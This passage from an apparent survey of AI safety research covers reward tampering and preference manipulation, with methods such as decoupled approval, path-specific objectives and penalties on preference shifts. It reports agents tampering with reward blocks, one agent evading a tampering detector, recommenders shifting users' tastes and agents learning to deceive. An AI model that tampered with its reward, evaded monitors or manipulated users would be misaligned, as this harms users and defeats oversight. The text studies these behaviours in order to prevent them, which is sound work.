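Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a 3D simulation that Kumar and colleagues designed to study this kind of tampering. REALab represents each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw like other objects. Moving one block changes the next score, and moving the other changes every later score in the episode.

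In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should pick up the small ones first.

A neural network gave approval in place of a person. It had learned the value of each action from rewards that no agent could corrupt, and it was not designed to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the score the simulation had supplied.

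| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
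| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate roughly measures how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than that.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and the short horizon, which all the approval agents shared. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The averages come from two training runs per agent. The approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs, so the reduction is unlikely to be noise. The policy-gradient agents' rewards, 13.4 and 13.7, are too close to show that either agent earned more.

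The agents' behaviour fits the theory. The standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. The approval agent without decoupling gathered apples until its route took it close to a block, threw the block for a high score and returned to the task. It had no reason to look for blocks, but it still gained by using one within reach.

The tampering detector was a second neural network, trained on examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It reduced the reward for suspected tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded one half. When tested on a standard agent it had not encountered before, it detected every episode with tampering. But the agent that trained against it eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Decoupling doesn't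 depend on recognising tampering. In the satisfaction file example, the user only has to see that overwriting the file isn't useful, and needn't know that it would corrupt the training. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining decoupling with a detector, so that the detector discourages the tampering it finds and the agent gains nothing from the tampering it misses.

Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. This time the network giving approval had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. In some tasks, an overseer who disapproves of tampering may be enough to keep it rare without decoupling, at least when the agent looks only one step ahead.

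The researchers also generated 1,000 small environments in which corruption depended only on the situation the agent reached, as the proof assumes. In each environment, the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the reward earned by the agent that supplied the approval. The version without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

### From blocks to people

The 3D results are weak evidence about how the method would work with an agent that changes what people want. Uesato and colleagues note that their assumption doesn't hold exactly in REALab, so the low tampering rates suggest the method can tolerate some violations. But according to Kumar and colleagues, the blocks can't permanently raise the scores of only particular actions, whereas Bob's acquiring a taste for conspiracy theories does roughly that.

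The blocks are also easier to avoid than a person is. Agents could complete the tasks without noticing the blocks, and the researchers had to adjust the blocks' distance from the apples so that agents would discover tampering at all. A personal assistant can't avoid its user. It learns to predict the user's reactions as part of its job, and Kumar and colleagues expect that it would naturally recommend some political content, some of it polarising.

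REALab also resets the blocks after each episode, which undoes the damage. Rohin Shah points out that many real changes would last. Decoupling stops training from reinforcing a tampering action, but in current systems it helps only after the agent has tried the action. That may be acceptable if only many attempts together would do serious harm, but not if a single attempt does lasting damage. He adds that a more advanced system, which reasons about its options before trying them, might never tamper if it had nothing to gain.

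Approval from real people would be harder to obtain than simulated approval. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score one by one. However, Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Decoupling also makes each judgement harder, because people have to imagine the consequences of an action that the agent didn't take.

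### Language models

Language-model research has taken up the general idea more than the algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues see decoupled approval as similar in aim to MONA, their own short-horizon method, because both steer an agent by something other than its future reward, but they consider decoupled approval's assumptions stronger. They also link it conceptually to their loan experiment in which approval came from a fixed copy's decisions and the hidden signals reappeared. The trained model could no longer gain by coordinating with its future self, but it could still gain by influencing the copy.

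Chatbots pose a more basic difficulty. An agent in REALab can ask about throwing a block without throwing it, but a person usually has to read a reply to judge it, and reading a flattering reply may be enough to flatter them. If so, flattery gets 5 points whenever the chatbot asks about it, whichever reply the chatbot sends. Helping gets 1, so the scores are the same as in ordinary training. The chatbot could instead ask about a neutral description, such as "praise the essay", but this would leave out the wording, on which the right judgement may depend.

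In a LessWrong post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as closely related to counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems that never train on feedback about an answer their human supervisor has seen. This separation is stricter, but it only works when the system has another way to score the hidden answers. It can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but it has no equivalent check for advice whose value depends on what the reader wants.

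## Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Decoupled approval only helps systems that learn from ratings. Many other systems earn their score from what people do, such as clicking, buying or, in Nina's case, planting, so they can raise it by changing what people want. Farquhar and colleagues propose keeping this kind of score but excluding whatever the agent earns by changing the person. They call this a path-specific objective, because it counts an action's effects only along permitted paths through the causal diagram.

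### Delicate and robust state

The designer first divides the world into two parts. The robust state, S, contains things the designer can write a sensible reward for, such as the bandwidth a recommended video uses. The delicate state, Z, contains things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a user's political beliefs.

A state can be hard to reward for reasons other than the difficulty of ranking people's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues give some that have nothing to do with psychology. A reward may be impossible to enforce. For example, if Z is the code that computes the agent's reward, an agent that alters the code can also remove the penalty for altering it. A reward may be illegal, for instance if Z is the price of an asset and deliberately moving it would count as market manipulation. The designer may also want a division of labour, as when a judge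 applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

Leaving Z out of the reward function isn't enough, because opinions still affect the clicks that a recommender is rewarded for.

### Scoring actions in an altered model

In the ordinary causal diagram, the agent's action and both parts of the state can affect both parts of the state at the next step. To build the altered model, the designer removes every arrow into Z from an action or the robust state, starting at the present step. If the designer removed only the arrows from actions, the agent could still affect Z indirectly. For example, an assistant could leave a seed catalogue on Nina's table, which changes the robust state, and the catalogue could then change her tastes. The arrows out of Z stay, so Nina's preferences still affect what she plants.

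Without its incoming arrows, Z has to get its values from somewhere else. The designer picks a default action, ā, and gives Z the values it would have taken if the agent had chosen ā. Call these values Z_ā. Let π be the policy the agent expects to follow later, and let ε stand for all the chance events that affect the outcome. The score of action a is then

U_{π, a, Z_ā}(ε).

This is the total reward that would result if the agent took a and then followed π, while Z developed as it would have after ā. The agent takes the action with the highest expected score. (The formal definition also subtracts the total reward under ā, but that amount is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice.)

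The altered diagram has no path from the action to Z, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. But the alteration exists only in the model that computes the score, and the agent's actions still affect Z in the real world.

Suppose Nina plants her own garden, and the default is to leave her alone. In the altered model, she plants vegetables for two months and flowers for four, whatever the assistant does to her tastes. If the assistant scores each month by the preferences she has in the model, leaving her alone brings 60 points, and putting her off flowers brings 56 because the weeding is neglected. If it scores every month by her present preferences, the totals are 20 and 16, so influencing her loses 4 points either way. When the assistant used her present preferences but predicted her real planting, it gained 36 points by putting her off flowers.

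The method also handles the case where a cookbook gave Nina a taste for herbs. An assistant with a counterfactual reward function gains by talking her back into flowers, because the hypothetical Nina never saw the book. A path-specific assistant starts its forecast from Nina as she is now. If she would keep wanting herbs by default, she plants herbs in the altered model whatever the assistant says, so it only loses 4 points by talking her out of them. The drawback is that the starting point includes any past influence on her, however it came about.

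### Three ways to fill in the values

Farquhar and colleagues consider a default policy the most principled way to obtain Z_ā. The designer chooses a policy they trust, simulates how Z would develop under it from the current state, and uses the result as Z_ā. This requires a good simulation of the whole system, including the person.

A designer who lacks such a simulation can use a rule for natural change, which predicts the next value of Z from the current state without modelling any particular policy. For instance, the rule might be that gardeners tend to move from vegetables to flowers after two months.

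The simplest option is to hold Z at its current value. This works when the designer can record Z and expects it to change little. With Z fixed, Nina's assistant would leave her tastes alone but, like a current-reward agent, wouldn't prepare for her switch to flowers.

Whichever option the designer chooses, the values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the designer took Nina's preferences from a survey that she answered after hearing the assistant's advice, the incentive to influence her would return. If the designer uses the values that Z takes under the agent's own policy, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. Because experiments can't measure these effects over more than one step, designers have to calculate them from a model.

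### An earlier version, and other methods as special cases

Taylor (2016) had earlier formalised the basic idea, suggested by Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In the main example, an agent maximises reward while ignoring its effect on the program that computes the reward, so it gains nothing by rewriting the program. Taylor's formula fixes the ignored channel's behaviour to what it would be under the agent's own decision. That decision is optimal if no other decision would score higher with the channel's behaviour fixed in this way.

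A comment on the post describes a flaw in Taylor's formula. In its example, a fair coin determines whether someone will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which has value only if the person presses the button, or a staple, which has value only if they don't. The agent should base its choice on the coin. But Taylor's formula draws the button press independently of the coin, so the agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever product is worth more. Farquhar and colleagues' version avoids this problem because its forecasts start from the current state, which includes the coin. Their version also covers many steps, during which the delicate and robust parts of the world affect each other.

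They go on to describe several of the methods from earlier sections as special cases:

| Method | Delicate state | How the method fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | The user's opinions | Fixed value |
| Current-reward optimisation | The reward function | Fixed value |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | Default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the reward | The agent's own policy, with a separately drawn action |
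| Rotating recommenders among environments | Not separated from the rest | Roughly a default policy, using the other environments |

This comparison helps explain why rotation worked poorly for Krueger and colleagues' news recommender. Each recommender eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so rotation weakens the incentive without removing it. The environments also drift apart over time, so they no longer show what would have happened from the current decision's starting point.

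### Barging past someone on a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts and the reward is small. The short path is fast, but a person is standing on it. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can change it by barging the person into the river to clear the way.

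| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | 0, and the person goes into the river | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and scores 10. The path-specific agent's model holds the person's position fixed, so a person who is on the path stays there in the model whatever the agent does. Pushing them and then taking the short way therefore appears to earn nothing, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1.

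The agent still responds to changes that it didn't set out to cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent observes their new position and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. This version sometimes barges by mistake and then uses the clear path, so its average reward is 1.43.

In a world this simple, a designer could penalise barging. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent would score −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the clumsy agent 0.9. The path-specific agent therefore behaves as it would if trained with the penalty, even though its reward doesn't include one. Its low score on the original reward isn't a failure, because that reward leaves out something the designers care about.

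### A simulated recommender

For a test closer to preference manipulation, Farquhar and colleagues reused Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has some probability of clicking on each type of article, and a level of loyalty that determines how often those users appear. A recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. A click makes that type of user more loyal, and seeing an article makes users slightly more interested in its topic.

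The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a company may try to win users' loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change their tastes. They trained twenty recommenders in parallel and used population-based training to select among them every ten steps.

The path-specific versions changed the score used for selection to how well each recommender would have done if users' preferences had developed without its influence. One version kept preferences at their starting values. Another used the preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations. A third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

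Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The test favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers had written the rules by which users' preferences changed and could calculate the alternatives exactly.

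The drift slowed but didn't stop. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. They drifted faster when a recommender was accurate, because it kept showing users their favourite topics. Rotation reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it also acted as regularisation, which eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased drift.

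### Stability

Removing the incentive makes people safe only if their preferences are also stable. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

Computer security draws a similar distinction between accidents and attacks. Requiring users to type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop a malicious user, while a secret password helps against both. Path-specific objectives are suited to protecting things from deliberate interference when those things are already fairly safe from accidents.

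It is still unclear whether people's preferences fit this description. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people think independently while others try to influence them from many directions. This argument seems weaker for a recommender that someone uses every day. Competing influences may partly cancel out, but the side effects of repeatedly showing someone the same topic all push the same way, as they did in the simulation.

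One counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable is much harder. If deliberate action can harm a state, it isn't stable under every possible behaviour, so its stability depends on which behaviours an agent without the incentive will produce. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They add that the other methods in the table also assume stability, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

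A proxy can also bring back the manipulation, as players' skill with a mace did in Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game. One response is to treat skill as delicate too. But a commenter on their post points out that each delicate variable the designer adds leaves the system less able to increase purchases. If the designer adds enough of them, choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

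Armstrong and Gorman also warn that the altered model may describe very few real people. The system has to predict what a player would buy if losing to a mace didn't raise their opinion of maces, so it needs examples of such players. Perhaps the only ones are artists who don't notice how powerful weapons are and buy the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose every player's opponents based on how artists behave.

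### Harm along an ignored route

An agent that ignores how its effects on a person change its score ignores losses as well as gains. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who, given their current outlook, would find radicalising content more interesting than anything else available. A path-specific recommender shows it, because it predicts clicks as though the user's outlook will develop in the default way. It doesn't try to radicalise the user, but it doesn't try to avoid doing so either, even if radicalised users would later click less. Similarly, the agent on the path has no reason to pull the person out of the river.

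An ordinary agent would therefore sometimes treat people better. In the earlier clickbait example, clickbait brings the most reward until users lose trust in the service. Suppose the designer marks trust as delicate and fills in its current value. In the altered model the user stays trusting, so the recommender shows clickbait. It switches to news only once the real user is disillusioned, and over ten steps it gets a total reward of 17, the same as a recommender that plans one step ahead. An ordinary recommender that plans all ten steps shows news nine times and clickbait at the end, for a total of 9 × 5 + 8 = 53.

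The designer could instead mark trust as robust, as the researchers did with loyalty in their simulation. The recommender would then have a reason to protect users' trust, but it could also gain by making them trust it more than it deserves. Classifying state as delicate or robust is therefore partly an ethical decision about which kinds of influence the agent may pursue.

An agent that uses the altered score can also badly misjudge how well it will do. In an example from the discussion of Taylor's post, an agent picks 0 or 1, and an opponent who sees the choice copies it. The agent scores a point only if the two numbers differ, so it never scores. If it picks at random and ignores its effect on the opponent, it calculates an expected score of one half. The error does no harm in this game because no strategy would do better, but an agent that ignores people's reactions could make the same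 mistake when a better choice is available.

In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain that a path-specific agent doesn't try to influence the user, which is different from trying not to influence them. One benefit is that the agent has no reason to stop people from developing new interests. But Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method does nothing about echo chambers and filter bubbles, where each recommendation narrows a person's tastes a little and the narrower tastes shape the next recommendation. They suggest combining the method with other techniques, such as giving human raters an AI assistant that warns them about manipulation. Adding a direct penalty for changing preferences would bring back some of the incentives that the path-specific objective removes.

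### Applications since 2022

Few researchers have applied path-specific objectives directly. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested them in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In the first, a player who is strong nine times out of ten chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the player's strength, and attacks only if the player retreats. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak player therefore earns 2 points by bluffing with a defence, but only 1 by retreating.

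The researchers then altered the game so that the opponent's behaviour no longer depends on what the player does. A weak player now gains 1 by retreating and nothing by bluffing, and the trained agent learned the honest policy.

In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who has to bet on the number. The agent usually earns points when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading them. Every point depends on the partner's bet, so once the researchers stopped counting effects that pass through the partner, no policy scored better than any other and the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that an agent trained this way won't deceive people, but it also won't learn to persuade, teach or coordinate with them.

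They compared the method with "shielding", which checks each improved policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and a test for deception. The test checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used the causal analysis rather than the objective itself. The most closely related method is MONA, a short-horizon training method for language models. Farquhar and colleagues cite path-specific objectives as an earlier analysis of incentives, but MONA removes the causal paths through future steps instead of those through a delicate state. They also note that the recommender that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions can be seen as a special case of MONA with no environment reward, only the forecast.

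## Penalising predicted preference shifts

Path-specific objectives remove a recommender's incentive to change people's tastes, but the recommender can still change them as a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users' tastes and lowering its score accordingly.

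### Predicting how a recommender would change people

In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u_t, and each item of content is a list x of the same length. The engagement, or value the user gets from the item, is the dot product u_t·x. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items and the user picks one. The recommender observes the slates and choices but never the preferences.

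To infer preferences from choices, the designer has to assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one, in which the probability of picking x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β u_t·x),

where β measures how consistently the user picks what they value most. The method then works as follows:

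1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates their next preferences. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training compares the prediction with what the user actually picked.
2. The designer runs a new recommender on the trained network. The recommender offers a slate, the network generates a choice, and both join the history from which the network makes its next estimate. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would develop.
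3. Two further networks estimate how the same user would have developed under a different recommender. One infers the user's starting preferences from their later behaviour, and the other predicts forwards from there.
4. The designer scores the new recommender's choices by the preferences it is expected to produce and by the alternatives.

The third step is needed because an earlier recommender may already have affected existing users. The designer does not specify how preferences change, whereas Krueger and colleagues did for their simulated news readers. The network has to learn this to predict choices.

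### Scoring each choice three times

Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust. They treat any departure from these as a warning sign, rather than trying to define bad changes. In the first safe shift, preferences stay at their initial value, u_0. The second is "natural" change, u_t^rnd, which is how the user's preferences would develop under random recommendations, a debatable stand-in for having no recommender.

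If x_t is the item the user picks under the new recommender, the distance from a safe course is

D(u, u^safe) = Σ_t E[u_t·x_t − u_t^safe·x_t].

This is the value of the user's choices under the preferences they have come to hold, minus the value of the same choices under the safe preferences. The penalised recommender maximises

Σ_t E[u_t·x_t] − ν_1 D(u, u_0) − ν_2 D(u, u^rnd),

where the first term is total engagement and the weights ν_1 and ν_2 set the size of each penalty. Substituting the definition of D gives

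(1 − ν_1 − ν_2) Σ_t E[u_t·x_t] + ν_1 Σ_t E[u_0·x_t] + ν_2 Σ_t E[u_t^rnd·x_t].

So the penalty amounts to scoring every choice three times and adding up the results. The three parts resemble objectives from earlier sections: real-time reward, initial reward, and reward under the preferences a person would have had without the agent. Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν_1 and ν_2 to one third. (Their pseudocode adds D where the text subtracts it, which would reward shifts. The subtraction is clearly what they intend.)

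### Four recommenders on simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users' preferences start at around 130° and drift towards ones that suit what the users expect to see. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences.

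Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and even more so near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Under random recommendations, most users' preferences drift towards 80°. A recommender that plans ahead therefore has an incentive to shift them to 270° instead.

The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and used 7,500 to train the user model and 2,500 to check it. They first trained and scored recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users change, to test the objective separately from errors in the user model. They compared long-horizon reinforcement learning with a myopic version that counts only the present step, each with and without the penalty. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

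| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender drove users into one narrow region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but the content users chose had negative value when judged by their initial or natural preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users closer to both safe courses. It also scored higher on the sum than the unpenalised version when a learned user model replaced the true dynamics.

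Penalising preference shifts gives a myopic recommender no reason to limit them, because a shift affects only later scores, which the recommender ignores. The penalty only makes it favour items that would also have suited the user's initial and natural preferences, and Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. The penalty therefore works as intended only on agents that plan ahead, which also have the most to gain from manipulation.

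### What the scores can show

Carroll and colleagues regard the sum as a better proxy for true value than any of its parts. By this measure, the ordinary long-horizon recommender is 35% worse than the myopic one, which is 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. But the penalised recommenders were trained on this same sum, so their high scores show that the training worked but don't establish that users were better served.

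The penalised long-horizon recommender had the lowest engagement of the four, 30% below the unpenalised version. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

The plots of users' preferences over time are better evidence, because training never scored the positions themselves. They show users of the penalised recommender ending up nearer to their initial and natural preferences. The simulation has no separate measure of users' welfare, so it can't show whether this is good for them. The researchers also chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate users, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do.

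### A distance that can fall below zero

Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative. The values in the table give a distance from initial preferences of 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57 for the ordinary long-horizon recommender and 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93 for the penalised one. D is negative when users value their choices less than their initial selves would have, and the objective then scores the shift as better than no shift.

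A recommender can exploit this by making people like what it shows them less. In the earlier clickbait example, suppose the designer penalises only the distance from initial preferences, with weight ν. The best ten-step plan, which saves clickbait for the last step, still scores 53, because the user's preferences haven't changed before the last choice. Showing clickbait throughout scores 8 before the penalty, but under the initial preferences it is worth 8 each time, or 80 in total, so D is −72 and the final score is 8 + 72ν. Once ν exceeds 0.625, constant clickbait scores higher, so strengthening the penalty makes the recommender worse.

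Other shifts leave D at zero. Suppose a user's preference moves 60°, from 130° to 70°, while they keep choosing items at 100°. Those items are 30° from the user's preference both before and after the shift, so their value is unchanged and D is zero. A change of preference affects D only if it alters the value of what the user chooses. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily replace D with another distance.

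Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use one that can't be negative. They penalise the squared difference between people's opinions and the opinions they would settle on without recommendations. Two further penalties apply to extreme opinions and to strong recommendations, while the engagement reward grows with the product of opinion and recommendation. For one person and one topic, writing w for the weight on each term, their condition for a well-behaved objective is

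w_deviation + w_extremity > w_engagement² / (4 w_exposure).

Doubling the weight on engagement thus requires quadrupling the penalties on opinions, unless the designer also raises the penalty on exposure. If the weight on engagement is too high, the optimal recommendations can let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no optimal recommendations. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions and how they influence one another.

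Whatever the size of the penalty, a policy can still benefit from shifting preferences if the shift increases engagement enough. Kanwal and Tran instead propose a hard constraint, which allows a policy only if it keeps preferences within a fixed distance of a baseline at every step and the sum of those distances stays within a fixed limit. They haven't tested this. They measure the distance between average preferences, so a policy that is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes might appear to have no influence.

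### Penalising shifts or removing the incentive

A penalty makes the recommender's objective depend, by design, on what users come to want. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the recommendations through the user's preferences to the penalty. The penalty can therefore restrain side effects. If a useful recommendation would also narrow someone's tastes, the planner counts the narrowing against it. Path-specific objectives remove that path, so they do not discourage such effects.

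But the recommender can also gain by reversing changes it didn't cause. Suppose Nina's assistant predicts from her starting tastes that she will want flowers from month three. A friend then gives her some herb seeds, and from month three she wants herbs instead. Four months of herbs are worth 40 by her actual tastes and nothing by her predicted tastes, so if she plants herbs, D is 40 and the score is 40 − 40ν. Talking her back into flowers takes 4 off the score but brings D to zero, for a score of 36, so the assistant gains by doing this whenever ν is above 0.1. A path-specific assistant wouldn't gain, because its forecast starts from her present tastes.

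The penalty therefore works better for preferences that shift easily by accident, provided the designer can predict them. It is riskier where people often change their minds for reasons the model doesn't include.

Another option is to penalise the consumption of harmful content rather than changes in preferences. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) balance clicks against this consumption when users' interests respond to what they see. In tests combining real film data with simulated behaviour, their policies led to more clicks and less consumption of harmful content than the alternatives. This approach doesn't penalise harmless changes of taste, but someone has to decide which content is harmful.

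### Beliefs and real users

For beliefs about facts, a designer can penalise bad changes without penalising good ones. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how much further a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it. They contrast this measure, "belief misalignment", with an older one that counts every change of belief, so that correcting a mistake counts as much as causing one. Carroll and colleagues need a baseline because there is no agreed truth against which to compare preferences.

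Abdulhai and colleagues trained a language model to play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. An ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 0.49 for belief misalignment and 0.53 for task success. Reinforcement learning to reduce belief misalignment lowered these to 0.11 and 0.40. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations gave 0.25 and 0.52, which is about two thirds of the reduction in misalignment with almost no loss of task success. As with the recommenders, the measure used to judge the result was also the training target. The buyers were also language models. Twenty people rated some of the conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings matched belief misalignment better than the other measures did, but none of them played the buyer.

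Researchers have measured belief changes in real people without training systems to avoid causing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares belief changes in people who talk to a model with those in people who read static cards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studied people talking to a manipulative chatbot and found no relation between conversation length and belief change. Penalising conversation length would therefore be a poor substitute for penalising measured belief change.

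*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a field trial for recommenders. The researchers used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative algorithms that promoted material such as credible news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

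These algorithms selected posts by their content, and the researchers surveyed people's attitudes separately. The researchers also meant to move attitudes in a particular direction, whereas Carroll and colleagues' objective would discourage any departure from the baseline that raised the value of what people chose. Nobody trains directly on survey results, probably because detecting so small a change takes thousands of people and several months. A designer who wants to penalise shifts during training therefore has to rely on a model's predictions of them.

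## Choosing what counts as no influence

The penalty on preference shifts compares changes in users' preferences with two "safe" courses, neither of which is clearly the one their preferences would have taken on their own. Counterfactual reward functions and path-specific objectives need a similar comparison, because they depend on how a person would develop under a harmless policy or a default action. The designer has to choose this baseline, and the choice can determine whether a system appears to influence anyone.

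### Defining natural change

In their model of changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues use an inactive agent as the baseline. Let π_noop be the policy of doing nothing at every step, and let ξ^θ = (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through. They then define three terms:

- The natural reward evolution is P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the probability of each sequence when the agent does nothing.
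- A policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

Influence in this sense can be good or bad, and the definition doesn't measure its size. Because the definition compares probabilities, it can also miss some influence. Suppose Nina, left alone, is equally likely to prefer flowers or herbs next year, whatever the weather. Her assistant makes her prefer flowers in wet years and herbs in dry ones, and half of all years are wet. Each preference is as likely as before, so by this definition the assistant hasn't influenced her, even though it determined her preference every year.

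Inaction is easy to define for a personal trainer that can stay silent, but harder to define for a recommender, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction in their clickbait example, because they expect a site that ranks posts by upvotes to show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary and advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction is hard to define.

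### One recommender, three verdicts

A hypothetical news app measures how hostile its readers are to supporters of the other political party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone involved agrees that less hostility is better. In May the average is 40. The app then introduces a new recommender, and by the November election the average is 50.

| Baseline | Hostility under the baseline | Difference made by the new recommender | Verdict |
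|---|---|---|---|
| Readers as they were in May | 40 | +10 | Harmful |
| Posts in date order, with no recommender | 50 | 0 | Harmless |
| The app's previous recommender | 58 | −8 | Beneficial |

In this example, the election campaign would have raised hostility by 10 points even if the app had shown posts in date order, and the old recommender made hostility worse. All three differences are correct. The comparison with May shows that readers changed, but not why. The comparison with date order is the one for deciding whether to switch recommendations off, and the comparison with the old recommender matters to a company deciding whether to upgrade. A company that wants a favourable result can choose that last comparison and describe its product as reducing hostility.

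Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content also disagree about which baseline to use. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers most often compare an algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, but some compare it with other recommenders, random recommendations or not using the platform at all.

### What each baseline needs

| Baseline | Data it needs | Where it misleads |
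|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | One measurement before the person uses the system | It blames the agent for every later change, and accepts whatever shaped the person earlier |
| Inactive agent | Evidence of how similar people develop without the system | People who avoid a system may differ from those who use it |
| Random recommendations | Records of people who saw random items, or a model that can simulate them | Random items also change tastes |
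| Trusted earlier system | Records from that system | It hides any influence that the old and new systems share |
| Measured control group | Random assignment and repeated surveys | It gives an average for a group, and only for the difference between the groups |

In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was how users' preferences would change if they knew all the available content, could take it all in and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the study used random recommendations as a substitute. These stop the recommender from steering users, but they aren't neutral. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, a random feed still pulled users towards the mix of articles in the catalogue.

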